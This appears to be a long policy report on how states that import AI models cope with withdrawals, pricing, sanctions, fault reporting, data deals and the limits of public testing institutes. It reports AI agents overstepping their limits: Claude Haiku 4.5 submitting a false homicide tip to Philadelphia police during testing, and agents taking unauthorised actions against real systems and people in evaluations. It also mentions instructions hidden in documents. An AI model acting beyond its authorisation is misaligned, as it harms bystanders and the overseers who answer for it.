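Suppliers withdraw models mainly for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave declining use as one reason for retiring a group of older models in 2025. A small country's clinics make little difference to worldwide use, however much they depend on a model. Customers can get a withdrawal reversed if enough of them object. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored GPT-4o after some paying users objected. It removed the model again the following February, about two weeks after announcing the removal (OpenAI, 2026).

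A supplier can raise its prices. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December 2026, when a three-week introductory offer ended. A similar increase would matter little for a tool like AI Consult. At 4 cents per patient, Penda's 400,000 annual visits cost about $16,000 in model fees, so a doubling would add $16,000 a year. A court that had a model read whole case files would face a much larger increase.

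Since May 2026, OpenAI has barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its self-serve platform from starting. Existing customers will lose the option to train new versions in January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will become unavailable when OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. A ministry that planned to adapt an OpenAI model to Somali by fine-tuning it on this platform would have to find another supplier.

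In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if they are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China. A local firm that supplies software to an African hospital, for example, could not use Claude if its majority owner were a Chinese company.

*Sanctions and export rules.* In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions. The services were email and office software, not AI, but the same legal pressure could apply to a hosted model.

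Export rules could also slow the supply of future models. Since November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between major releases to double if it loses access to such computing power entirely.

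*Restricted release.* Developers also withhold some of their most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models first to selected partners and have slowed or paused other releases. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes special access to cybersecurity models for approved defenders. A clinic that checks prescriptions can manage without such models, but a national cybersecurity agency may find it harder, especially if attackers obtain similar tools before the agency is approved.

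None of these cases involved a clinic, court or welfare office that lost its model on a foreign government's orders. Importing states have reason to fear that, but suppliers already routinely retire models on short notice.

### How does an importing state learn of a fault?

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a website where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

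Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published an account of this and other incidents two days later. The notice came 81 days after the tip, and Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to the delay. The tip had been in the police website's records all along, but the police did not know that a machine had sent it until Anthropic told them.

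Philadelphia had advantages that a foreign ministry may lack. It is in Anthropic's home country, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each US agency involved. The incident also happened in Anthropic's own testing. If a customer's system had caused it, the supplier's records could have been deleted before anyone investigated, because the standard log periods described earlier are no longer than 30 days. A ministry would need its own logs to investigate a fault after 81 days.

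Even routine notices that a model is being retired may not reach the health ministry. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire. Anthropic emails customers of its own API and advises those on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. At a clinic like Penda's, the customer may be the clinic or its software supplier. The ministry will hear about the retirement only if one of them passes the message on.

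There is little public evidence of stronger duties in government contracts. In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic that gives government developers training, usage credits and access to Claude. *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (Rachel George, 2026) notes that the public announcement does not explain how the agreement handles data, prices after the credits run out or the right to leave. The memorandum's full text may cover these points and may also require Anthropic to report faults, but outsiders cannot check.

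Legislation can fill part of the gap for those it covers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act gives a Kenyan ministry no right to these reports, even if the same fault affects its clinics.

### Data in exchange for money and technology

Zimba (2026) reports in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* that at least nine African countries have agreed to send health data and biological specimens to the United States within five days of a request. The US government may pass them to up to ten American organisations, which the agreements do not name, to develop tests and treatments. The countries that sent the material would have to pay for any resulting treatment and wait until the United States had met its own needs.

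These are health-aid agreements, not contracts for AI. They matter here because local health records are what a ministry needs to test a model, and also what a company needs to improve one. The terms and their fate have varied:

| Country | Data terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Shares aggregated data and gives the US access to health information systems | An appeal court let the deal go ahead for now in October 2026; the legal challenge continued |
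| Uganda | Gives the US real-time access to nine national systems for seven years, with data aggregated and identifiers removed | Signed |
| Zambia | Government had the clauses on individual data and specimens removed | Government announced in October that it would sign |
| Zimbabwe | Rejected the deal, partly over data and specimens | The US ended all health aid in September 2026 |

Large sums are at stake. Kenya's agreement offers up to $1.6 billion in US support over five years, and Zambia expects $1.5 billion. A government can refuse the data terms and still reach a deal, as Zambia's revision shows, but refusal can also be costly, as it was for Zimbabwe.

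US senators have asked whether American companies could use the data to train AI models, and George found no public answer. A State Department spokesperson said that neither the government nor private companies receive personally identifiable information under the agreements. If that is true, it protects individual patients, but it leaves open who may profit from a country's combined records.

George compares AI partnerships with tied aid, which the recipient had to spend on the donor country's goods. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that tying raises project costs by 15% to 30%. George argues that AI partnerships can make a country dependent on a supplier without any such condition. A ministry starts with free credits for one company's model, then trains its staff and builds its software around it. By the time the credits run out, changing supplier has become expensive.

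Anthropic and the Gates Foundation pledged $200 million over four years in May 2026 for health, education and other work. Anthropic's half consists of Claude credits and technical support. A foundation director told Reuters that governments' fear of dependence had shaped the programme, and the partners plan to release their African-language datasets openly. Those datasets would help a ministry test or adapt any company's model, but the credits are useful only while it uses Claude.

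One argument for such deals is the shortage of health workers. Sub-Saharan Africa needs nearly 6 million more, and Rwanda has about one for every 1,000 people, less than a quarter of the World Health Organization's threshold for a shortage. A government that turned down free tools until it could build or buy its own might leave patients without help for years. A ministry that accepts credits is also still allowed to use another model.

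It is unclear how much dependence AI credits create. The OECD's range comes from conventional aid projects, and nobody has measured an equivalent for credits. Penda's design suggests that the model need not be the main obstacle to switching, since it costs little and staff can replace it easily. It is harder to replace the records system, the data format and the people who know how everything fits together.

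That makes Botswana's ten-year agreement with M42, an Abu Dhabi health company, a more serious test of George's argument than a batch of credits. According to *M42 Enters Africa With 10-Year Health Systems Partnership* (2026), the agreement covers digital health, a national genomics programme, precision medicine and staff development. M42 and a sister company will also work with the government on supplies of medicines and equipment. Botswana's health minister expects fewer avoidable delays for patients, and M42 argues that countries can skip outdated systems and build digital ones from the start.

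A long commitment can justify investments that a company would not make for a two-year contract. But the announcement contains no terms on who controls the health and genetic data, how M42 must report faults or how Botswana could leave the agreement. A government that depends on one partner for digital systems, genomics and help with medical supplies may hesitate to challenge it over any of them. The models will also be replaced many times. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI retires it in December 2026. If the models in Botswana's systems last as long on average, about seven will be retired before the agreement ends.

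### Would an open-weight model solve the problem?

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as it likes. The supplier cannot switch the ministry's requests to another model, charge more for the copy it already has or withdraw that copy. Testers can examine the model's internal workings, fine-tune it on local cases and rerun an old test years later. If the Nairobi trial had used such a model and named the exact file, another team could repeat it in 2030.

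The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in early December. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates a larger gap for cybersecurity.

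A lag of three months matters little to a clinic, because a ministry that waits for trial evidence is already using an older model. The Nairobi results, for example, came out 14 months after the first patients enrolled. But the estimates describe the largest open models, and do not show how well they handle Amharic or Kenyan guidelines. The small models that a ministry could run on modest equipment are weaker, and Grimbly's tests suggest that people would have to handle most of the African-language questions.

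Running a large model takes specialised chips, reliable electricity and engineers who can respond at night. One engineer's salary could exceed the roughly $16,000 a year that Penda's clinics would spend on model fees. Self-hosting makes more sense for a national service that spreads the cost over millions of visits, or for a court that cannot send its files abroad.

Security also becomes the state's job. A developer that hosts its own model can add a filter for all customers as soon as it discovers a new attack. With a downloaded model, the ministry has to hear about the attack, install a defence and check that the defence does not block legitimate requests. If the ministry keeps patient records on its own servers, no foreign host handles them, but this helps patients only if the ministry can protect those servers. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies of a faulty model, so every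 country that uses it has to find and replace its own.

Paying a commercial host to run the open-weight model is a compromise. The ministry can move the same model file to another company if the first one raises its price or closes the service, but it still sends its data to a host and needs someone to check that the host is running the agreed version.

A ministry can also keep an open-weight model in reserve while it uses a closed one. Software like Penda's can switch between them, so clinicians need not lose their tool if the closed model is suddenly shut down. But the reserve model needs its own instructions and alert thresholds, and staff have to test it on local cases before they need it.

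## Which public bodies test frontier models, and for whom?

A ministry with no testers can look to public bodies that test frontier models in other countries. Ten of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from Latin America or South Asia. Governments set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

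Members compare methods and have published three joint testing exercises, none of which tested a system that a particular clinic, court or welfare office uses. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues is a separate project that reviews existing research and does not test models.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the guidance's four topics: choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping logs and fixing faults during a test. The guidance is for third-party evaluators. A ministry could use most of it, but the advice on drawing out full ability suits a different purpose. An institute testing for cyberattack risk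 wants to know the most a model can do in skilled hands, whereas a clinic needs to know what the model usually does for a tired nurse who types a short prompt.

Three members also published essays on harder questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems, using realistic environments and a mix of automated and human marking. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except where details would help attackers or leak test questions into training data. France's advised evaluators with little money to decide first which result would change a decision, then start with a light test and test further only if it finds something. This advice fits a ministry choosing between two chatbots.

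### Five institutes compared

The institutes differ greatly in size, but few published figures allow a fair comparison. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Author lists roughly indicate how many people each institute could spare for joint work. Adan and colleagues estimated the counts below for the 2025 exercise on agents.

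| Country | Authors credited | What its institute does | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11 | Tests capabilities, safeguards and how much a model helps people do dangerous things | None; companies choose which models to submit |
| United States | Did not take part | Works within the standards agency NIST; co-led the first joint exercise | Other parts of the government have restricted releases |
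| Singapore | 12 | Led or co-led all three joint exercises; publishes methods for testing | None; the country's testing frameworks are voluntary |
| Kenya | 4 | Has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing power of its own | None in force; a bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers |
| India | Not a member | Runs a safety institute outside the network | None for the institute |

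India is not in the network, so no Indian institution took part as a member in the agent exercise. The exercise included Hindi and Telugu, and Telugu gave some of the worst results. Germany is not a member in its own right either, but it decided in June 2026 to create an institute.

### Institutes that can test but cannot order a change

Other countries also lack these legal powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa and the EU as well as Britain, India, Kenya and Singapore. Eleven of the 20 have a body for evaluating general-purpose AI.

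Of those bodies, only the EU's AI Office has an enforcement role. It carries out the Commission's powers over developers. The other ten are the institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. The list omits Kenya's institute, which also belongs to the network. Kenya is in the sample, so at least 12 of the 20 have such a body. Kenya has no binding law on general-purpose AI in force.

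If the British institute finds that a model helps people break into hospital computers, it can tell the developer and publish the finding, but it cannot require the developer to fix the model or delay its release. A ministry abroad that relies on the result therefore gets, at most, a warning.

Developers are seldom legally required to test their models. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. Two of those six require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. (The paper's abstract lists only the EU, but its findings include Korea.) Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and 30 allow or require an independent assessor. Most of the 136 also name a kind of test without setting a pass mark, so two suppliers could do very different work and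 both truthfully tell a ministry that they had done "safety testing".

Some governments get compliance without a law on AI, by using their position as a buyer or supervisor:

- Japan's guideline for government purchasing, issued in 2026, asks for checks before a generative AI system goes into use and again after a major model update. It has no legal force outside procurement, but a company that wants the contract has to comply.
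- The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank that ignored this guidance could put its licence at risk.
- New South Wales, an Australian state, requires its agencies to follow an assessment framework that asks whether they can shut a system down.

These rules bind the organisation that uses the model, which is within the government's jurisdiction, but not the foreign developer. The commentator Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that such states can achieve most this way, because trying to constrain frontier developers from abroad is politically fragile. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the 20 have already taken that path. Rules for users are also limited, because a health ministry, for example, can refuse a tool that gives bad advice but cannot find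 out from the clinic how the developer trained the model or what its internal tests showed.

The mapping understates in some respects what governments can do, because it leaves out defence, national security and general laws that do not deal specifically with general-purpose AI. For example, a medicines regulator might be able to ban an unsafe diagnostic tool under ordinary medical device law, but the mapping would not count that power. The mapping is also a working paper, and it covers rules as they stood on 30 July 2026. One researcher searched each jurisdiction, and outside experts then checked the results.

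### Who controls an evaluation?

An institute can also lack control over its own tests. Adan and colleagues built a framework for examining this, which they call PAAI after its four parts:

- *Power* has two components. Design authority is control over what a test measures and how evaluators score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and access to the model.
- *Access* covers the terms on which someone else provides those resources, including how long they last and whether the provider can withdraw them.
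- *Adequacy* is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the results.
- *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish what they find and carry on without anyone's approval.

A ministry might write excellent test questions about its own pension rules but run them with free credits from the company whose model it is testing. It would control the design of the test but not the infrastructure needed to run it. If the company declined to renew the credits after a bad result, the testing would stop.

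Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources:

| Project | Subject | Design | Resources | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual exercise | Safety in ten languages | External | External | None documented |
| Joint agent exercise | Fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | Partly Kenyan | External | Minimal |
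| Georgia Tech and Google study | Cultural bias about herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study | Ultrasound scans of fetuses | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
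| Qhala critique | Weaknesses of HealthBench | African-led | None used | For the critique only |
| Rwandan review | AI in universities | African-led | None used | For the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | A small model for five African languages | African-led | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | African-led | African-led | High |

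In the Barcelona study, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain did the modelling and analysis. Adan and colleagues say the analysis took place in Spain because it required a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority that the African hospitals could not supply. The cost of computers cannot explain the choice, since the whole study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

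Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, shows that a team can control an evaluation without a large data centre. It used about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant, and published its models openly. The universities behind SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label some of their 115,000 tweets. Uhura, by contrast, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI.

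African teams that had only design authority were never more than partially independent. This is partly by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also code a foundation's grant as money the evaluator controls, but free computing from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control. This distinction is reasonable, because a company can withdraw credits at will and may be the subject of the test. But grants also end, and Sunbird would need a new one to continue its work.

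All 12 projects ran on temporary resources, and none had all three of its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's institute comes closest, with a permanent team and a mandate of several years but no computing power of its own. This lack of lasting capacity matters more than the quality of any single study to a ministry whose supplier retires models every few months, because someone has to repeat the test on each replacement.

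### What each institute did in the joint exercises

The same framework can show whether this dependence is a problem specific to poor countries or one that affects shared testing in general. Adan and colleagues recorded what each network member did in the three joint exercises. This gave 29 records, with ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, in which the United States did not take part.

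| Institute | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or designed new parts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and United Kingdom | All three | All three | All three |
| United States | First | First | First |
| Japan | Second | Second | Second |
| Australia | None | Second and third | Second and third |
| France | None | Third | Second and third |
| South Korea | None | Third | Third |
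| EU AI Office | None | Third | None |
| Kenya | None | None documented | Third |
| Canada | None | None documented | None |

In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The pilot's report lists only those three institutes, so the other seven records are blank. The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and safety in ten languages, and the third, in July 2025, covered agents. In all three, the institutes that led the work also ran the models.

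Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them. France was the only other participant outside the lead institutes to write new tasks. But Singapore's institute ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, and its guides were used for the scoring. France, South Korea and Australia also contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and each ran models.

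Canada's role was much like Kenya's. It translated, marked and analysed the tests in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. National wealth alone therefore does not explain the division of work.

Having one institute run all the tests can make results easier to compare. If ten institutes ran the same model with different settings, nobody could tell whether a gap between Kiswahili and French results came from the language or the settings. Central testing also saves each member from paying for the same work. But when a developer releases a new version, Kenya may have to rely on the central institute to find out whether the fraud tasks still succeed against it.

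The reports do not show whether Kenya could do that. They may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so a missing entry does not prove that an institute never ran a model. The reports also do not record whether Kenya and Canada asked for their roles, accepted them to save money or had no alternative. Private agreements might also give members a right to reuse the tools. Both models in the multilingual exercise were open-weight, so lack of access to them was probably not the obstacle. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle several of these points.

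They also note that the automated judges did worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the scoring, though the smaller judge's weak support for those languages could also explain this.

### When Washington asked developers to wait

An importing state that wanted to rely on another country's tests would probably consider Britain's institute first, because of its funding and its leading role in all three exercises. But Britain also imports most of its frontier models, and its institute tests them before release only because developers agree.

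In 2026 the US government began to limit that access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan reports that earlier in the year it had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In September Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, saying only a set of American organisations could use it.

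On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

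An administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. That is a serious reason if a model can find weaknesses in government software, because each organisation with early access adds some risk of a leak. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, so a delay that protects American systems leaves those in other countries less secure. A second team of testers may also find problems that the first one missed.

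On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request and would let developers give Britain early access again. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the news to the Telegraph alone. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when the story was published. If the account is right, developers are allowed to share their models with Britain but still not required to.

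The two newspaper reports appeared seventeen days apart, which is more than a quarter of the time Google will have kept Gemini 4 Argon on general release.

The effect on institutions abroad depends on what they use the British results for. Once a model is on sale, British testers can use it through the API like any other customer, so a clinic that adopts a model several months after release may lose little. A national cybersecurity agency loses more, because it needs to know what a model can do before attackers get it.

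A ministry that relies on Britain's institute may also misread a lack of published results. If the institute publishes nothing about a model, it may have found no serious fault, or it may have had no access, so a ministry that treats silence as approval could be wrong. The ministry should ask which version the institute tested, when, and whether the developer or the US government limited the work. The same questions apply to Singapore's institute, since Singapore has no legal claim on American developers either.

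### What an importing state can read

A good deal of evidence about frontier models is public. Developers publish system cards, long documents that describe a model's tests and known risks. These cards are often the most detailed source, but the developer chooses the tests and decides how much to disclose.

Institutes add results that companies might not have looked for. In July 2026 the British institute and two developers published accounts of agents that took unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the British institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. A welfare office that wants an agent to send letters or change records could act on that finding straight away by requiring an official to approve each action until the office has done its own tests of the agent.

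The private non-profits METR and Apollo Research also test models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. METR also advises the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of a model. Evaluators told researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues that they get inconsistent access to models and have days rather than weeks to run a test.

Some evaluators now have more than API access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. These assessors can see things that no importing state could find through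 an API, but the developers still decide what the arrangements cover.

Most of this work concerns dangers that are similar everywhere, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons or an agent that ignores its limits. The questions that a public office has to answer are more local:

| Question | Nearest public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does a clinic's tool follow the country's current malaria guideline? | Scores on general medical benchmarks | The national guideline, the clinic's instructions and local patients |
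| Does a court's summary leave out a tenant's rent receipt? | Scores on tests with long documents | Complete case files under local law, with an expert's list of what matters |
| Does a benefits chatbot turn away people who qualify? | Joint tests of fraud and data leaks in several languages | The country's rules and claimants whose entitlement is known |
| What share of a tool's alerts will be correct? | Error rates from another population | The local base rate and error rates |
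| Did anyone test the version now in use? | Reports that name a model and date | The supplier's record of what it currently runs |

Published evidence is still useful for deciding what to test locally. If a system card shows that a model is prone to following instructions hidden in documents, a court can include some in its test files, since litigants could hide them in real ones. If two candidate models differ greatly in safety, a ministry can drop the less safe one before it pays clinicians to mark hundreds of cases. Ministries can also borrow methods, such as Singapore's advice on testing a whole system, without waiting for a foreign institute to test how a model handles their pension rules, but people who know those rules have to supply the test cases and the correct answers.

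## Why do so few countries have people who can test AI?

A health ministry that wants to check a chatbot against its own malaria guideline needs someone to run the test, clinicians to mark the answers and an official who can refuse the product. Few countries that import AI have a public body that brings these people together. Researchers disagree about why, and each explanation implies a different remedy.

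### What a regulator needs

Regulatory capacity is a public body's ability to do the work its rules describe. It depends on expertise, money, legal power, independence and enforcement. For AI, expertise means people who can design a test and interpret the results. The body needs money to pay them every year, not just for one project. Legal power lets them demand records from a supplier or refuse a product. Independence lets them publish an unwelcome result without losing their jobs, their budget or their access to the model. Enforcement means clinics stop using a tool when the regulator withdraws it.

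A government body can have expertise, money or legal powers and still be unable to act. Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise and money but cannot order a developer to change a model. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board has legal powers over medical devices but decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope.

Inspecting more often does not guarantee better results. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes work with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspections at some factories. Compliance at those factories rose only slightly. The additional inspections were random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose to make. An AI regulator would also need complaints, incident reports and logs to decide which systems to test. Without them, a larger staff could spend its time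 testing harmless systems.

### Institutions that look the part

A government can set up a regulator without giving it the ability to regulate. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) call it isomorphic mimicry when an organisation gains legitimacy by copying the outward form of a successful one elsewhere without doing the same work. In one of their examples, rural schools in India had teachers on the payroll, but a research team found in 1996 that 48% of teachers in the areas it surveyed were absent.

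Copying persists because it can be the safer choice for staff. Donors and ministers can give them a reason to try things and fix what fails by rewarding results. But if modern-looking laws and organisation charts are rewarded instead, staff do better by producing those.

African countries show a similar gap between plans and practice in AI. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy Oxford Insights, report that 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have an AI strategy or are preparing one. Thirteen countries commit in their strategies to monitoring risks, but only four include a detailed method for assessing them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26.8% of the African states it covers showed concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

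These figures fit the idea of mimicry but do not prove it, because new institutions usually start with a document. The important question is whether they do more over time. Kenya's institute marked answers in one joint exercise and wrote its own fraud tasks in the next, five months later, which suggests that it was learning. But outsiders evidently disagree about whether such an institute exists. In the same year as those exercises, Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute.

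Rich countries have a milder version of the problem. The OECD's 2025 Digital Government Index found more progress on strategies and frameworks than on using them consistently. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* (2026) reports that governments in Southeast Asia now find it harder to put AI principles into practice than to define them.

Pritchett and colleagues also warn against "premature load bearing", or giving a young organisation more work than it can handle. Suppose a law required a new institute to test 50 public AI systems and to retest each one once a year, after a model change. If marking each test took one person four weeks, the marking alone would occupy about nine people full-time. A team of four would have to skip most of the tests or approve systems based on paperwork, and paperwork approvals could become a habit.

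Countries can import some methods. Pritchett and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which every country can adopt without inventing its own. Countries can likewise adopt software that sends 1,000 questions to a model and records the answers. But a foreign institute cannot judge for them whether an answer applies their pension rules correctly.

### What readiness scores measure

Oxford Insights' national AI readiness index measures how well a government can harness AI to benefit the public, so it may not show which countries have people who can test AI. It covers 195 countries and combines 69 indicators into six scores out of 100. The table shows three countries from the January 2026 version, which corrected errors in the scores published a month earlier.

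| | Brazil | Egypt | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rank | 22 | 52 | 68 |
| Policy capacity | 88.0 | 100.0 | 69.0 |
| Governance | 78.2 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| AI infrastructure | 65.5 | 47.7 | 39.2 |
| Public-sector adoption | 94.8 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| Development and diffusion | 46.6 | 47.7 | 35.5 |
| Resilience | 67.9 | 61.1 | 70.7 |

Policy capacity scores cover a clear national vision for AI, resources to pursue it and international cooperation, but they do not show whether a country has people who can test AI. Egypt and Australia both score 100. Australia's institute ran models in two of the joint testing exercises, while Egypt does not belong to the network, though it may have testers who work outside it. The overall rank does not show testing capacity either. Canada ranks 12th and Kenya 68th, yet neither has a documented model run in those exercises.

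A country's adoption score can rise while its oversight falls behind. Brazil's score of 94.8 indicates that its government is good at putting digital services and AI to use, but using more systems also gives it more to test.

Among other indices, the IMF's measures how well a country could adapt to AI, and the World Bank found that Rwanda, India and Ghana score higher on it than expected for their economies. OECD (2026) introduced an index of national AI capabilities and of progress in carrying out the organisation's recommendation on AI. UNESCO's readiness assessment covers a country's laws, skills, economy and infrastructure. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe such assessments as country-level diagnostics and suggest that UNESCO's follow-up work also include audits of systems in use.

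The indices also rank countries differently. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five of them and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Adding two more indices lowered the average to 0.33. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, partly because some indices rank about 40 countries and others more than 170. But even when the indices measured the same thing, innovation and research, their average correlation was only 0.58.

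Levy Yeyati, who proposes an alternative index, warns that governments may "invest for the index" by publishing strategies or opening showcase institutions, which is one way mimicry could pay off. To find out whether a country can test AI, it would be more useful to ask for its latest test report and check which version staff tested, what they decided and how soon they could repeat the test.

### Are people, money, access or laws missing?

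The four main explanations overlap, but each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few skilled people | Funded posts stay empty, or only foreign firms bid for audits | Training, better pay, teams shared between ministries |
| No one pays for audits | Qualified local bidders appear once funders start to pay | An evaluation budget in every grant and contract |
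| No control over computing and models | An existing team starts to retest every new version once it has secure access | Access and computing that the supplier cannot withdraw |
| No legal duty | Audits increase where a duty takes effect but not in similar sectors without one | A binding duty with penalties |

Experienced auditors are scarce even in rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37% of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. Developers can also offer the same person more money than a ministry, and civil-service pay scales may prevent the ministry from matching the offer.

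Importing states do have skilled people. African teams have led evaluations in dozens of languages, and a ministry's own clinicians and caseworkers are best placed to mark an AI system's answers. It is hard to know how severe the shortage is until governments advertise permanent posts at competitive salaries and see who applies.

Pritchett and colleagues argue that training staff changes little if their organisation cannot use what they learn, though they do not dispute that staff often lack skills. Someone trained to test AI would achieve little in a ministry that has no budget for tests and no one willing to refuse a product.

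Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditors are scarce mainly because of a lack of demand, and that firms and experts will appear when someone requires audits and pays for them. According to a government study they cite, Britain had 524 firms selling AI assurance (a wide range of services that check or certify AI) in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. By contrast, Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but allocates less than 0.5% of it to oversight and governance, which is at most about $21 million, or around $4 million a year.

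The comparison doesn't show what created Britain's market, since British firms also had wealthy customers and a large pool of specialists. Galdon Clavell and Magaard sell audits, so they would benefit if funders followed their advice. But they have some direct evidence. All of their own evaluations in poorer countries took place because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for them.

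By one estimate, about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development. None is known to make independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. If those funders set aside 2%, they would have $7 million to $12 million a year for evaluation.

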